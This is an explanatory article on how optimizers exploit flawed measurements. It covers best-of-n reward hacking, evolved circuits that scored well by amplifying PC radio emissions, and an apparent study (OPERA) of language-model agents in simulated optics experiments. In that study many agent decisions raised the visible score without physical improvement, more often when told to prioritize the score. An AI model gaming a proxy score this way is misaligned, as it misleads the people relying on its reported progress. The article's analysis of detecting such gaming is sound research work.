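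If the laboratory had wrongly believed the angle was less than about 27 degrees, the rule would have let the search continue and lose everything it had gained. With a correct bound, the rule prevented every drop in true reward in the simulations, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of that reward, depending on the task. It is pessimistic by design, since it stops as soon as any true reward within the bound could fall. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by evaluating the true reward directly where possible, even if this is expensive. A laboratory could do this with a withheld reference. Waiting for the reading to level off would not work. Wahi points out that the true reward can begin to decline while the proxy is still improving, and in the two-pump case the reading rises throughout the decline.

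When a search picks the candidate with the highest reading out of n, the pick's expected true value can change direction more than once as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that it changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose that one candidate in a million in the worked example is a real breakthrough, with a true value of 8 and a reading above the artifacts. The pick is then worth 1.93 on average with 100 candidates, −0.91 with 10,000 and about 4.7 with a million, so its expected value changes direction twice. Shifting and capping the true values to meet the theorem's conditions would not remove either change.

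Gui and colleagues prove a version that allows for this. Their result uses a curve that shows the average true value at each rank when all candidates are ranked by reading. As n grows, the expected true value of the pick can switch between rising and falling no more often than the curve does. If the curve never falls, a larger search never lowers that expected value. In the worked example without breakthroughs, the curve rises through the lowest 99.9 per cent of readings and then drops to −1. Large searches depend almost entirely on the top of the curve. With 64 candidates, about half of the picks come from the top 1 per cent of readings.

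Gui and colleagues found few such drops in real data from language models. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. In six, all of which involved writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than answers overall. In one of these six, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was about 6 percentage points lower at 32. In three others, it fell from the second candidate onwards. Each question had only 32 answers, so a fault affecting one answer in 1,000 would have had little effect on these results. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested.

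## Evolved circuits that scored well by picking up a computer's radio signal

The artifacts in the worked examples were hypothetical. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a real one, which arose in a hardware search at the University of Sussex. The set-up had the main parts of a self-driving lab: a genetic algorithm proposed electronic circuits, a programmable board built each one, and instruments scored it.

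Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own repeating signal, in this case 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers usually set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor that charges and discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell left capacitors out.

The algorithm could connect 10 transistors in almost any way on a circuit board. The board is a 48-by-48 grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. Each candidate circuit was encoded as a string of numbers specifying which switches a PC would close. The algorithm copied each generation's best string unchanged into the next and made new ones by splicing and mutating the strings of high-ranking circuits. A run took several thousand generations.

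### The score

After setting the switches, the PC waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle. It then took 20 samples of the output, 100 microseconds apart, which makes 2 milliseconds in all. Each sample recorded the amplitude, or the size of the signal's swings, and the frequency. The frequency came from a converter that responds to any signal larger than 10 millivolts (mV) and puts out a voltage proportional to its frequency. The score was

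a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz,

and a alone if f is 60 Hz or lower.

Here a is the average amplitude and f is the average frequency. The last bracket equals 25 kHz when the circuit is on target and shrinks by 1 kHz for every kilohertz of error in either direction. The fraction divides the lowest of the 20 frequencies by the highest, so it is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an erratic one. The constant k converts frequency into volts, and Layzell set the converter so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts.

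The first term rewards amplitude even when the signal is only noise. Layzell added it because a network of transistors oscillates only under precise electrical conditions, which almost never arise by chance. In preliminary runs he had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, which left the search with no partial successes to improve on. Rewarding the amplitude of any signal let amplifiers count as partial successes, since an oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds part of its output back into its input. But it also rewarded amplifiers without that feedback.

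If a is in volts, the amplitude term adds little to the score once a circuit earns credit for frequency. A real oscillator exactly on target with an amplitude of 100 mV would score 3.10. A 30 mV signal at 30 kHz would score 2.43 if it stayed steady for 2 milliseconds, whatever its source. Early in a run, when no circuit earns frequency credit, amplitude determines the ranking. The algorithm chose parents by rank, so even a tiny difference in amplitude could then help a circuit reproduce.

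The set-up guarded against two known artifacts. Because of the 60 Hz limit, circuits earned no frequency credit for picking up hum from the mains supply, which alternates at 50 Hz in Britain. The converter prevented aliasing, in which widely spaced samples make a fast signal look like a slow one. For instance, a 30 kHz signal sampled 40,000 times a second can give the same readings as a 10 kHz signal. The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) met their targets through aliasing, by oscillating at a multiple of the desired frequency. Neither precaution excluded radio waves at other frequencies.

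### Ten oscillators and some radios

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target and with an amplitude of at least 100 mV. Bird and Layzell could not fully explain how these circuits worked. When they simulated one with all the stray capacitance they expected in the hardware, it did not oscillate. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 per cent. That is good evidence that the circuit was generating its own signal, because a relayed signal would have kept the frequency of its source.

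Some other circuits scored well but produced quite different signals on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time. These signals were only 10 to 50 mV, and their frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were probably amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs. The waves were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

To pick up such waves, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The board's copper tracks acted as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance, or opposition to current, of at least 100 million ohms. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance by bringing a hand close to the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high while the person stayed close, then fell if the person was earthed. An ordinary input would have drained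 the small charge that a nearby hand induces.

The hand test shows that the circuits could respond to weak electric fields, but not where the signal came from. The paper does not report switching the PCs off to see whether the signal disappeared. Graham-Rowe (2002), in *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, writes that exhaustive testing identified one long track as the antenna, and quotes Bird's guess that a single mutation made reception possible. His article describes one winning circuit, while the paper describes several whose signals were weak and erratic.

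If the goal is to build an oscillator, V is how well the circuit generates its own 25 kHz signal, and M is the score. The radio circuits were artifacts because they had a high M and almost no V, and the cause would recur whenever the PCs were on. A run that settled on one was a case of measurement exploitation. The failure was extremal. In a conventional circuit, a steady output frequency usually means that the circuit is oscillating, partly because engineers avoid leaving sensitive inputs unconnected. The genetic algorithm had no such rule, and it reached circuits for which this inference was wrong.

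The oscilloscope served as a withheld reference because its trace did not affect the score. It revealed the radios because their signals looked weak and unsteady when viewed for longer than 2 milliseconds. A strong, steady broadcast at 25 kHz would have looked like a perfect oscillator on the oscilloscope too. To catch that, the experimenters would have needed to test where the signal came from, for example by putting the board in a metal box that blocks radio waves.

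### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

In an earlier experiment on the same kind of board, the oscilloscope became part of a circuit. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes evolving a NOT gate, whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. The algorithm could use two transistors, and it scored each circuit by comparing the output voltages for 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order. The circuits made almost no lasting progress for about 2,000 generations. Then one appeared that consistently scored just above zero, and 50 generations later the best score was close to the maximum.

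The finished gate had no connection to the board's 0-volt line, so current was completing its path through the oscilloscope, which has an input impedance of 10 million ohms. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell later reported that a simulation of the circuit worked when a resistance represented the oscilloscope, which confirmed the oscilloscope's role.

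The score was accurate for the circuit on the bench, because the gate did turn high inputs into low outputs and vice versa. Whether the score counts as an artifact depends on V. If V is performance with the oscilloscope attached, V and M agree. If V is performance elsewhere, the gate scored well but was useless, which is another extremal failure. A conventional gate that works on the bench normally works without the oscilloscope too, because its designer gave it a path to 0 volts.

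This complicates the use of a withheld reference. Layzell kept the oscilloscope's trace out of the score, but the oscilloscope was still wired to the circuit and supplied something the circuit needed. A reference instrument has to either leave the sample unchanged or measure it after the search has finished using it.

Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell attribute this to a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage that got past their filters. The oscillators did not depend on interference from the iron the way the radios depended on interference from the PCs, because once the PC set the switches again, the circuit oscillated whether the iron was on or off.

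The circuit depended on the order in which the PC set the switches, but repeating the original procedure would never have revealed this. When the PC set them in a different order, the circuit failed to oscillate, perhaps because only the original order left an electric charge in the right place.

These oscillators generated their own signal at the right frequency, so they were not artifacts in the way the radios were. But the score left out robustness, much as the plate reader's three wavelengths left out the rest of a dye's colour. If V includes continuing to work after a small disturbance, M overstated V. The test ended 7 milliseconds after the PC set the switches, so it gave little evidence of how a circuit would behave over an afternoon.

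Circuits can also come to depend on faults in the equipment. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center describes experiments in which researchers had powered the evolving circuits through a faulty wire. Repairing the wire often disabled many of the most promising circuits.

### A chip that did its task by unexpected means

A circuit can exploit physics that its designers did not plan for and still do what they wanted. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used a genetic algorithm to configure 100 cells of a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had no clock, and a signal crosses each cell in a few billionths of a second, so it had no obvious way to time a wave lasting up to a thousandth of a second. But after about 4,100 generations, its output switched cleanly between 0 and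 5 volts when the tone changed.

Only 32 of the cells contributed. A few of these had no connected path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but its output became unsteady when the chip was much hotter or colder. Moving the configuration to another part of the chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent.

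This circuit relied on physics as unexpected as the radio's, but it did tell the tones apart. V and M were both high, so this was not measurement exploitation. The circuit's sensitivity to temperature and position would matter to a manufacturer, as the switching order would for the oscillators.

Thompson scored each circuit by the difference in its average output voltage between the two tones, and he had to remove an artifact from this score. The averaging circuit responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a plain connection from input to output would have earned some credit without distinguishing them. The search could not improve on these useless circuits until he scaled the readings for the two tones by constants that differ by about 0.7 per cent. Such a small error could trap the search because no circuit in the first generation could do the task at all.

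### The radio as a new sensor

Bird and Layzell present the radio as a discovery in a paper about how new senses evolve. They argue that it is only the second device whose sensors arose in a way that resembles the process in nature. Their natural example is the small bones of the mammalian middle ear, which descend from bones that supported the gills of fish and later formed part of the jaw. Similarly, the board's copper tracks were meant to connect switches but came to serve as an aerial.

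They credit the first such device to the British cybernetician Gordon Pask, who demonstrated it in 1958. Pask passed current between electrodes in an iron sulphate solution, where metallic threads grew along the paths that carried the most current. When the system behaved as he wanted, he supplied more current, which allowed further growth. In about half a day, he trained a device to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although he had not designed a sensor for sound.

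Bird and Layzell think three conditions make this possible: the device must operate in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed function, and those parts must respond to many kinds of influence. They consider it practically impossible to simulate the process, because a programmer has to decide beforehand which influences can reach the device.

The same argument explains why laboratory artifacts are hard to list in advance, since nobody decides beforehand which influences can reach a real instrument. A search in simulation could not have produced the radio unless someone had programmed in the PCs' emissions, but simulations also have extremal failures. Layzell warns that circuits evolved in simulation are unlikely to work in hardware if they use transistors in unusual ways, because the software models transistors accurately only in conventional uses.

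Pask rewarded his device for telling sounds apart, so he wanted a sound sensor. Layzell's score was meant to reward oscillation, and the radio was useless for that purpose, but it was the experiment's most interesting result for the study of how sensors evolve. The score could not have revealed this because it recorded the radio only as a fairly good oscillator. Examining the circuit afterwards led to the discovery.

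The two goals also require different experiments. Someone who only wanted oscillators could have required every input to be properly connected, which would probably have prevented the radio from evolving. Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make evolved circuits easier to understand, but point out that a constrained search loses the possible advantages of unconventional designs, including new sensors.

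## How often scores rise without physical improvement: three optical experiments

The radio circuits show that a search can settle on an artifact, but Bird and Layzell do not report how often a change raised a circuit's score without making it a better oscillator. Counting such cases requires measuring the true value after every step, which is hard on real equipment but easy in a simulation, where the software already has that value. *OPERA* reports this kind of count for language-model agents running three simulated optical experiments. It compares each change in the score with the change in physical performance.

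### The experiments and the three levels of measurement

In beam shaping, the agent tries to make a laser beam form a chosen pattern. A spatial light modulator delays the light by a different amount at each pixel, and a lens focuses the light onto a detector. The set of delays, called a phase mask, determines the pattern.

Structured-light reconstruction measures the shape of a surface. A projector casts stripes onto it, a camera photographs them from another angle, and software works out the height of each point from where the stripes fall.

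Interferometry measures much smaller differences in height. The instrument splits a laser beam, reflects one half off the specimen and recombines the two. The image is bright where the two waves arrive in step and dark where they are out of step. Software uses the brightness to estimate how far one wave lags behind the other (the phase), which depends on the height of the surface.

At each step, the agent chooses an operation from a library, combines several or writes a new procedure. It might change the mask, project another pattern or process the recorded data differently. The surrounding software checks the proposal, runs it and deducts any usage from a fixed budget. Taking another photograph uses some of the budget, while reprocessing old ones uses none.

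The researchers separate three quantities:

- L1 is a list of residuals. Each one measures how far the observations depart from a particular physical condition, such as the light staying inside the intended region.
- L2 is the visible score, a single number that summarizes progress. It corresponds to the reading M.
- L3 is physical performance, which the researchers calculate by comparing the agent's result with a withheld reference. It stands for the true value V.

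The software calculates L1 and L2 from the same observations, so the residuals give the agent no access to the true surface or phase. The residuals keep information that the score omits or merges into one number. The agent never sees L3, and it cannot score its own results because the software calculates all three.

A decision counts as a score increase without physical improvement if

ΔL2 > τ₂ and ΔL3 ≤ τ₃,

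where Δ is the change produced by the decision and each τ is a tolerance. The tolerance for L2 reflects how much the score varies when someone repeats the same test, so ordinary noise should rarely trigger the rule. Suppose both tolerances are 0.02. A step that raises the score by 0.10 and physical performance by 0.01 counts. A step that raises them by 0.10 and 0.05 does not, although the score exaggerates the improvement. The rule therefore catches increases with little or nothing behind them and ignores those that are merely inflated.

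### The rates

The main experiment covered 90 independent problems and 7,486 valid decisions. Another 74 attempts were invalid or failed. Some agents saw only the score, while others also saw the residuals. The researchers used two instructions, a neutral one that asked for the next valid operation within the remaining budget and one that told the agent to prioritize an immediate increase in the score. The problems, available operations and budgets stayed the same.

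| Instruction | Score alone | Score and residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Put the score first | 39.0% | 1.9% |

With the score alone, nearly a quarter of decisions met the counting rule without any instruction to favour the score. Adding that instruction raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. With residuals, the instruction raised the rate by only one point, but this roughly doubled it, a proportional increase at least as large as with the score alone.

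GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max worked under all four combinations. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on a smaller set of 60 problems, which the researchers left out of the paired comparisons. The gap between the two kinds of feedback appeared across the models. It also survived when the researchers recalculated the rates with 25 combinations of stricter and looser tolerances, and when they turned GPT-5.1's reasoning mode on. (Reasoning was off in the main experiment.)

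The percentages are shares of all valid decisions, including those where the score fell or stayed the same. Among decisions that raised the score, the share without physical improvement must have been at least as high. Agents with residuals may have had low rates partly because they raised the score less often, which would have given them fewer chances to break the rule. But this alone cannot explain the results, because these agents also did better at the physical task on a separate set of 270 test problems.

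A counted decision is also only a single step, whereas measurement exploitation requires the search to settle on an artifact. An agent might take a poor step, see little further progress and recover. It might also take a step that only helps later, such as recording a pattern that becomes useful once it has recorded two more. The rates measure how often a single step raised the score without improving the physical result, not how many experiments ended with a high score and a bad result.

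### Light outside the target

In beam shaping, the score did not fully account for light that missed the target, so it could rise as more light moved outside the intended region. The agents' operations drew partly on a published method that deliberately accepts uncontrolled light outside a chosen signal region in exchange for more freedom to match the target inside it. *A high-accuracy algorithm for designing arbitrary holographic atom traps* (Pasienski and DeMarco, 2007) describes this method, which was designed to make smooth patterns of light for holding extremely cold atoms. The algorithm calculates the pattern that the current mask would produce. It replaces the calculated brightness with the target's inside the signal region and only rescales the calculated pattern outside it. It then traces the edited pattern back through the lens to obtain a new mask, and repeats.

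For a uniform square of light, the typical error was 1.5 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for an older method that tries to control the whole plane. But only 45 per cent of the light landed in the signal region, compared with 99 per cent for the older method. For a pattern shaped like a thin wire, the error was 2.9 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the older method, and 19 per cent of the light landed in the signal region, compared with 97 per cent.

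The error formula does not measure this loss because it rescales the pattern and the target to contain the same total light within the area where they are compared. A mask that sends four-fifths of the laser's power outside that area can therefore score almost perfectly. Pasienski and DeMarco reported the lost light separately and accepted it because the atoms occupy only a small part of the plane. An agent given only the error would have had no reason to consider the loss.

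Whether the stray light matters depends on the experiment. *Robust Digital Holography For Ultracold Atom Trapping* (2011) warns that uncontrolled light beside a trap could make it harder to load atoms or let them leak out. An atom trap could therefore work badly despite an excellent fit inside the region.

### Coverage without depth

The structured-light score could rise because more of the surface appeared to have a measured height, even though the number of valid heights had not increased. This can happen because of how the stripes encode position. In a Gray code, the projector shows a series of black-and-white stripe patterns that give each column its own sequence of dark and light. Ten patterns can label 1,024 columns. A camera pixel records one digit per pattern, and the full sequence identifies the column that lit it. The software then calculates the height by triangulation.

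*GUSLO* (2025) reports that errors in reading a pixel's digits are most common at the edges of stripes, and that too much or too little exposure also causes them by reducing the contrast. If the columns run from 0 to 1,023 in the standard code, misreading only the first digit of column 100 gives column 923. Unless the software rejects this result, the pixel still receives a height, which raises a score that counts covered pixels.

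Many systems, including the simulated one here, also project smooth stripes that repeat across the surface. A pixel's position within a stripe gives a fine measurement, and the Gray code identifies which stripe the pixel is in. *High-speed and high-efficiency three-dimensional shape measurement based on Gray-coded light* (2020) describes "jump errors" at the boundaries between codes, caused mainly by defocus and motion. A pixel with such an error can have a precise position within the wrong stripe.

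This kind of score is especially easy to raise when an agent can freely reprocess its photographs. For instance, it could make the software accept dimmer pixels, which would increase coverage without a new photograph. The study used separate residuals for unusable depth measurements and gaps in coverage, so filling a gap with bad data would improve one and worsen the other.

### Why interferometry suffered less

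In interferometry, a better score more often came with a better result. The instrument records several images and shifts the phase by a known amount δₖ before each one. The brightness of a pixel in image k should be

Iₖ = A + B cos(φ + δₖ),

where A is the average brightness, B is the contrast and φ is the phase that the experiment is trying to find. Software chooses the values of A, B and φ that best fit the recorded brightness, and the score reflects how good the fit is. Since φ is part of the curve, a fault that distorts the phase will often spoil the fit too.

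*Optimization based evaluation of grating interferometric phase stepping series* (2018) gives an example from a related technique that shifts a grating between exposures. The grating's actual positions differed slightly from those the software assumed. Adjusting the assumed positions to improve the visible fit also reduced hidden systematic errors in the final images, because the incorrect positions had harmed both the fit and the images.

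The fit still cannot reveal every error. With only three images, a curve with three adjustable values can pass through every point exactly even if the phase shifts are wrong. Phase also repeats after a full cycle, so with the red laser used in the hardware tests, a sudden step of about 0.3 micrometres in the surface would leave the brightness unchanged in every image and could go undetected even when the fit is perfect.

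A good result could also be temporary. When the researchers altered the conditions of the interferometry task, 40 runs with residuals reached the target, but 12 of them later fell below it. With a fixed expert sequence, only 11 runs reached the target, and 9 of them later fell below it.

### What the residuals contributed

A separate control tested whether the agents needed a list of residuals or just the missing information in any form. With the score alone, 39.5 per cent of decisions raised the score without physical improvement. The rate fell to 11.6 per cent when the agents also saw one number that combined all the residuals with equal weight. With separate residuals, it was 2.3 per cent.

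About three-quarters of the reduction therefore came from adding a single number. This suggests that much of the problem was an incomplete score, which a laboratory could partly fix without redesigning its feedback. The remaining gap is plausible because a sum can improve while one of its parts gets worse. If the mismatch inside the target falls by 0.3 and the stray light rises by 0.2, the sum improves, and the increase in stray light is visible only in the separate residuals.

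Labels also helped. Agents that received the correct values with names, units and limits used 8.6 per cent less of the total budget than agents that received the values unnamed and in shuffled positions. Adding descriptions of the physical conditions reduced use by another 5.3 per cent.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) found a different pattern in 50 text-based games. Agents that were told where their proposed action had failed and what value the checker had observed did little better than agents given the raw error message. Most of the gain (42 to 44 percentage points for two models) came from also listing the allowed alternatives. The optical agents had a library of allowed operations under every kind of feedback, which may be why telling them what was wrong was enough to help.

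The researchers also checked whether residuals led the agents to better operations. They copied the simulated experiment at a particular decision and tried the agent's choice alongside five alternatives. A random choice would pick the operation with the greatest physical benefit about 17 per cent of the time. In structured-light reconstruction, agents with the score alone picked it only 2 per cent of the time, which suggests that following the score led them away from the best operation. Agents with residuals picked it more often, but still only 34 per cent of the time. This part of the audit used only three groups of problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

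On the 270 test problems, agents with residuals reached the physical target and stayed there until the end in 75.8 per cent of cases. The rate was between 33.9 and 60.1 per cent for the four main reference strategies: a fixed expert sequence, random selection, selection by score alone and a strategy with fake residuals. The fake residuals matched the real ones in number, timing and range of values but were unrelated to the experiment, so the extra numbers alone do not explain the improvement.

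More specialized algorithms were much harder to beat. Under familiar conditions, the agents used about as much of the budget as constrained Bayesian optimization, which searches for high scores within physical limits, and slightly more than optical methods designed for each task. Under altered conditions, they used less than these two methods, by 2.6 and 4.6 per cent of the total budget respectively. Their final physical performance was lower by 1.2 to 2.0 per cent of the full scale.

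A fixed rule with no language model performed almost as well as the agents when it received the same residuals. The agents used 0.9 per cent less of the budget than this rule overall, but they used slightly more under familiar conditions. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the residuals measure, with the language model adding some ability to adapt when conditions change.

### From simulation to instruments

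The researchers chose residuals for the conditions they knew the score omitted, and they acknowledge that extending the system to a new instrument requires knowledge of that instrument. The rate of 0.9 per cent therefore applies when the people choosing the residuals already understand how the score can mislead. Residuals chosen without that understanding may not reveal the problem, just as residuals for amplitude and steadiness would not have revealed the evolved radio.

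The 23.6 per cent rate is no more general, because it depends on how much the score left out. An engineer who expected stray light would probably have penalised it more strongly. A real laboratory might have a better-designed score and a lower rate, or it might have faults that neither the simulations nor the residuals cover.

Every decision in the main experiment took place in simulation. The researchers then froze some of the selected procedures and replayed them on real instruments, without letting the agents respond to the results. They did not measure on hardware how often scores rose without physical improvement.

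The structured-light test was the most thorough. It used three hardware configurations with six paired repeats each, and a separate laser instrument supplied the reference heights. In the main configuration, the agents' procedure used an average of 60.0 per cent of the budget to reach the target, compared with 95.8 per cent for a fixed Gray-code sequence. This is good evidence that the procedure worked outside the simulation, but it does not show how a procedure chosen from the score alone would have performed on the same equipment.

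The beam-shaping mask also transferred to the hardware, with some loss of sharpness. Its spots were 0.67 units wide, against 0.59 in simulation and a target of 0.50. Only 18 per cent of the light reached the target region, close to the 15 per cent in simulation. A high share may be difficult to achieve with a target of 100 small spots in a grid, but the result shows that a mask selected with residual feedback can still send most of the light elsewhere.

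The interferometry test was weaker because it had no independent measurement of phase. The researchers compared brightness patterns and found a correlation of 0.96 with the reference. This confirms that the instrument could carry out the procedure and produce a similar image, but the phase calculated from the images could still have been wrong.

No independent replication or published criticism of *OPERA* seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The researchers have released their code and the record of every decision, so others can recalculate the rates under different rules. Measuring the rates on real instruments would take new experiments, with a reference measurement before and after each decision.

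## Why stronger search can reach artifacts sooner

The optical experiments varied what the agents could see and which goal the instructions stressed, but not the strength of the search. A stronger search should find good materials sooner. It may also find artifacts sooner, because an optimizer working from readings alone cannot distinguish them from good materials. Whether it does depends on how the laboratory strengthens the search, which it can do by testing more candidates, learning more from each result, or letting the optimizer change more variables.

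### More candidates

Suppose an artifact fills 0.1 per cent of the space of possible recipes. A search that picks recipes at random reaches it after 1,000 trials on average, and half of these searches reach it within 693. Faster equipment doesn't change these numbers, but it completes the trials in less time. In the dye laboratory, Qin and colleagues' robot took about 4.5 minutes to make and measure a mixture, so 1,000 mixtures would take a little over three days. People who made ten a day would need 100 days, which would give them more time to notice something odd.

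### Better use of each result

A guided search can find the artifact in far fewer than 1,000 trials if readings start to rise as recipes approach it. For instance, a recipe near the point where a dye clumps might produce a few particles and a slightly higher absorbance, and recipes closer to that point might produce more. If this slope covers the 5 per cent of the space around the artifact and readings are flat everywhere else, random trials reach the slope after 20 attempts on average, and the search can then climb. The artifact fills one-fiftieth of the sloping region, so if each successful step halves the area left to search, six steps are enough. At three trials per successful step, the climb takes 18 trials and the whole search takes about 38.

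The evolved radios may have had a slope of this kind, since Layzell's amplitude reward gave partial credit for any signal.

Guidance doesn't help a search find an artifact that is an isolated spike. A mistyped entry in a calibration table might inflate the reading at one pipette setting without affecting neighbouring settings, so results elsewhere would give no sign of it. A guided search may even be less likely than a random one to find such a spike, because it tries fewer unexplored recipes. If none of the 36 guided mixtures in one of Qin and colleagues' Bayesian runs landed on the spike, the 12 random ones would have a 1.2 per cent chance of hitting it, compared with 4.7 per cent for 48 random mixtures.

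Suppose that readings also rise towards the best real material, over 40 per cent of the space. A search that climbs the first slope it finds starts on the artifact's slope in 5 cases out of 45, or 11 per cent, and otherwise ends at the real material. Restarting the search is a standard way to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre recipe, but here it makes the final choice worse. A search that restarts ten times and keeps the highest reading climbs the artifact's slope at least once in 69 per cent of campaigns, and it keeps the artifact if the artifact reads higher than the best material. At about 20 trials per climb, that campaign takes 200 trials, while 200 random trials would have only an 18 per cent chance of hitting the artifact.

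### Speed-ups measured in laboratories

*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that compared an algorithm's choices with a reference method, most often random sampling. The acceleration factor, its measure of speed-up, is the number of experiments the reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. Reported factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be larger when there are more variables to set. If the same factors applied to the artifact with slopes, a guided search would reach it after about 170 trials at the median factor, and after 10 to 770 trials across the full range.

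That is only a rough guide, because most of the values come from replayed data or simulations. Only 7 of the 33 listed come from physical experiments run for both methods, and some of the 33 compare one algorithm with another. The values also depend on the starting point. One laboratory measured 150 recipes for light-emitting quantum dots, spread evenly over nine variables, and the optimizer then beat the best of them within four guided experiments. The reported factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4, which leaves out the 150 experiments the optimizer had already learned from.

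A more basic limitation is that these factors measure how fast the best reading rises, because Adesiji and colleagues define progress as the highest value observed so far. A campaign that went straight to an artifact would therefore show an excellent speed-up. The factors are evidence that guided search finds high readings quickly, but they don't measure how often those readings reflect real improvements.

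The benefit of guidance also depends on how long the campaign lasts. Adesiji and colleagues compared the best results of guided and random searches after equal numbers of experiments. The advantage of guidance peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrank as random sampling caught up. With four variables, guidance would make the most difference at around 40 to 80 experiments, while a very long random search would find the artifact anyway.

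They also simulated searches for a single smooth peak in two dimensions. The number of experiments a guided search needed grew in proportion to the steepest slope, so narrow peaks took longer to find. But its advantage over random sampling also grew, because narrow peaks slowed random sampling even more. All of the simulated peaks had slopes, so the results do not extend to an isolated spike. They do suggest that a guided search can still find a narrow artifact if readings rise around it.

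Adesiji and colleagues expect that rescaling the measured property to make its slopes gentler would speed up a search. The same rescaling would presumably also help the search climb the slope of an artifact.

In the dye laboratory, where both optimizers were guided, the Claude agent reached each of the first two targets 11 mixtures sooner than Bayesian optimization. Seven of those 11 came from starting with 5 fixed mixtures instead of 12 random ones, so better use of later results can account for at most the other 4. The difference was much larger on the third target, which only the agent reached.

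The agent was faster on the second target, but Bayesian optimization ended with the better match. Its smallest error was 0.004 units of absorbance, compared with the agent's 0.008. Each method ran only once per target, so none of these differences is reliable. If they are real, an agent that needs fewer mixtures to reach a true match would probably also need fewer to reach a false one with similar slopes.

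### Giving the optimizer more to change

The dye laboratory's agent controlled only four volumes, so it could not have moved the plate reader however well it reasoned. Widening an optimizer's range of actions can therefore put artifacts within reach that a narrower search could never find. It can also make an existing artifact take longer to find. If a laboratory doubles the space of recipes and the new half contains no artifacts, a random search will need 2,000 trials on average to find the artifact in the original half.

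A recent search for better solar panels shows how quickly a wide range of actions can lead to false gains. Flat panels miss much of the morning and evening sun. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, a horizontal panel catches only about a third of the light it would catch facing the sun. Bernardi and colleagues showed in 2012 that three-dimensional arrangements of panels could collect several times more energy from the same roof area. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) tried to improve on those designs using two Google systems.

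One of the systems, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), searches through computer programs. A language model reads a program and its score, then writes a modified version, and the successive versions form a branching tree. In this case, each program produced a list of triangles, each representing a solar panel. The model could write any code to set the number, size and position of the panels.

A simulator scored each structure by the energy it would collect in one day. For every six minutes of daylight, it drew a line from each small piece of panel towards the sun, checked whether another panel blocked it, and calculated the power, including light that bounced once. M was the simulated energy, and V was the energy the structure would collect if someone could build it.

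The first search found structures that scored about four times as high as a flat plate. Some of their panels floated in the air, which let light reach the panels below. The simulator may have modeled the light correctly, but it had no rule requiring panels to be supported. The other system, Google's coding agent Antigravity, identified the problem and proposed a check. The check starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves to every panel that shares a corner with one already reached. If any panel isn't reached, the structure gets a heavy penalty. The check also rules out panels on thin posts, which a builder might accept.

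Brenner and colleagues ran the search again, and it found a different fault. The new structures contained slivers less than a millimetre across and panels stacked almost on top of one another. At such small distances, the simulator did not detect when one panel blocked another, so several panels could collect the same sunlight. The cause may have been a rule that programs for tracing light often use, which ignores obstacles extremely close to a surface so that rounding errors don't make the surface shade itself. Some structures also escaped shadows by extending outside the permitted box. Brenner and colleagues added penalties for overlapping panels and strict limits on position, then searched again under three limits on panel area.

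| Structure | Panel area allowed (flat plate = 1) | Daily energy (flat plate = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted Sawtooth | 3 | 1.82 |
| High Table | 3 | 1.99 |
| Open Cube, from 2012 | 5 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a central divider | 5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | 20 | 2.29 |

The High Table, which has east and west walls with a roof between them, collected 89 per cent as much energy as the Open Cube with 40 per cent less panel area. The cavity beat the Open Cube by 2.9 per cent. The Tilted Waffle did slightly worse than the cavity, although its area limit was four times as high. Any structure allowed under the lower limit should also fit under the higher one, so the search that produced the Tilted Waffle probably missed better designs.

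All of these results come from simulations of direct sunlight on a single June day in Boston, and Brenner and colleagues did not build any of the structures. The later designs passed every check the researchers had added, but a remaining error of 3 per cent could account for the cavity's whole lead over the Open Cube. The false gain from floating panels was far larger than 3 per cent.

The study did not compare its search with a narrower one, so it doesn't measure how much sooner the wide range of actions led to the faults. A search limited to adjusting the height and tilt of a fixed set of connected panels could not have produced floating panels, but it also could not have produced the High Table unless someone had included that shape among its options.

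### Evidence from AI systems

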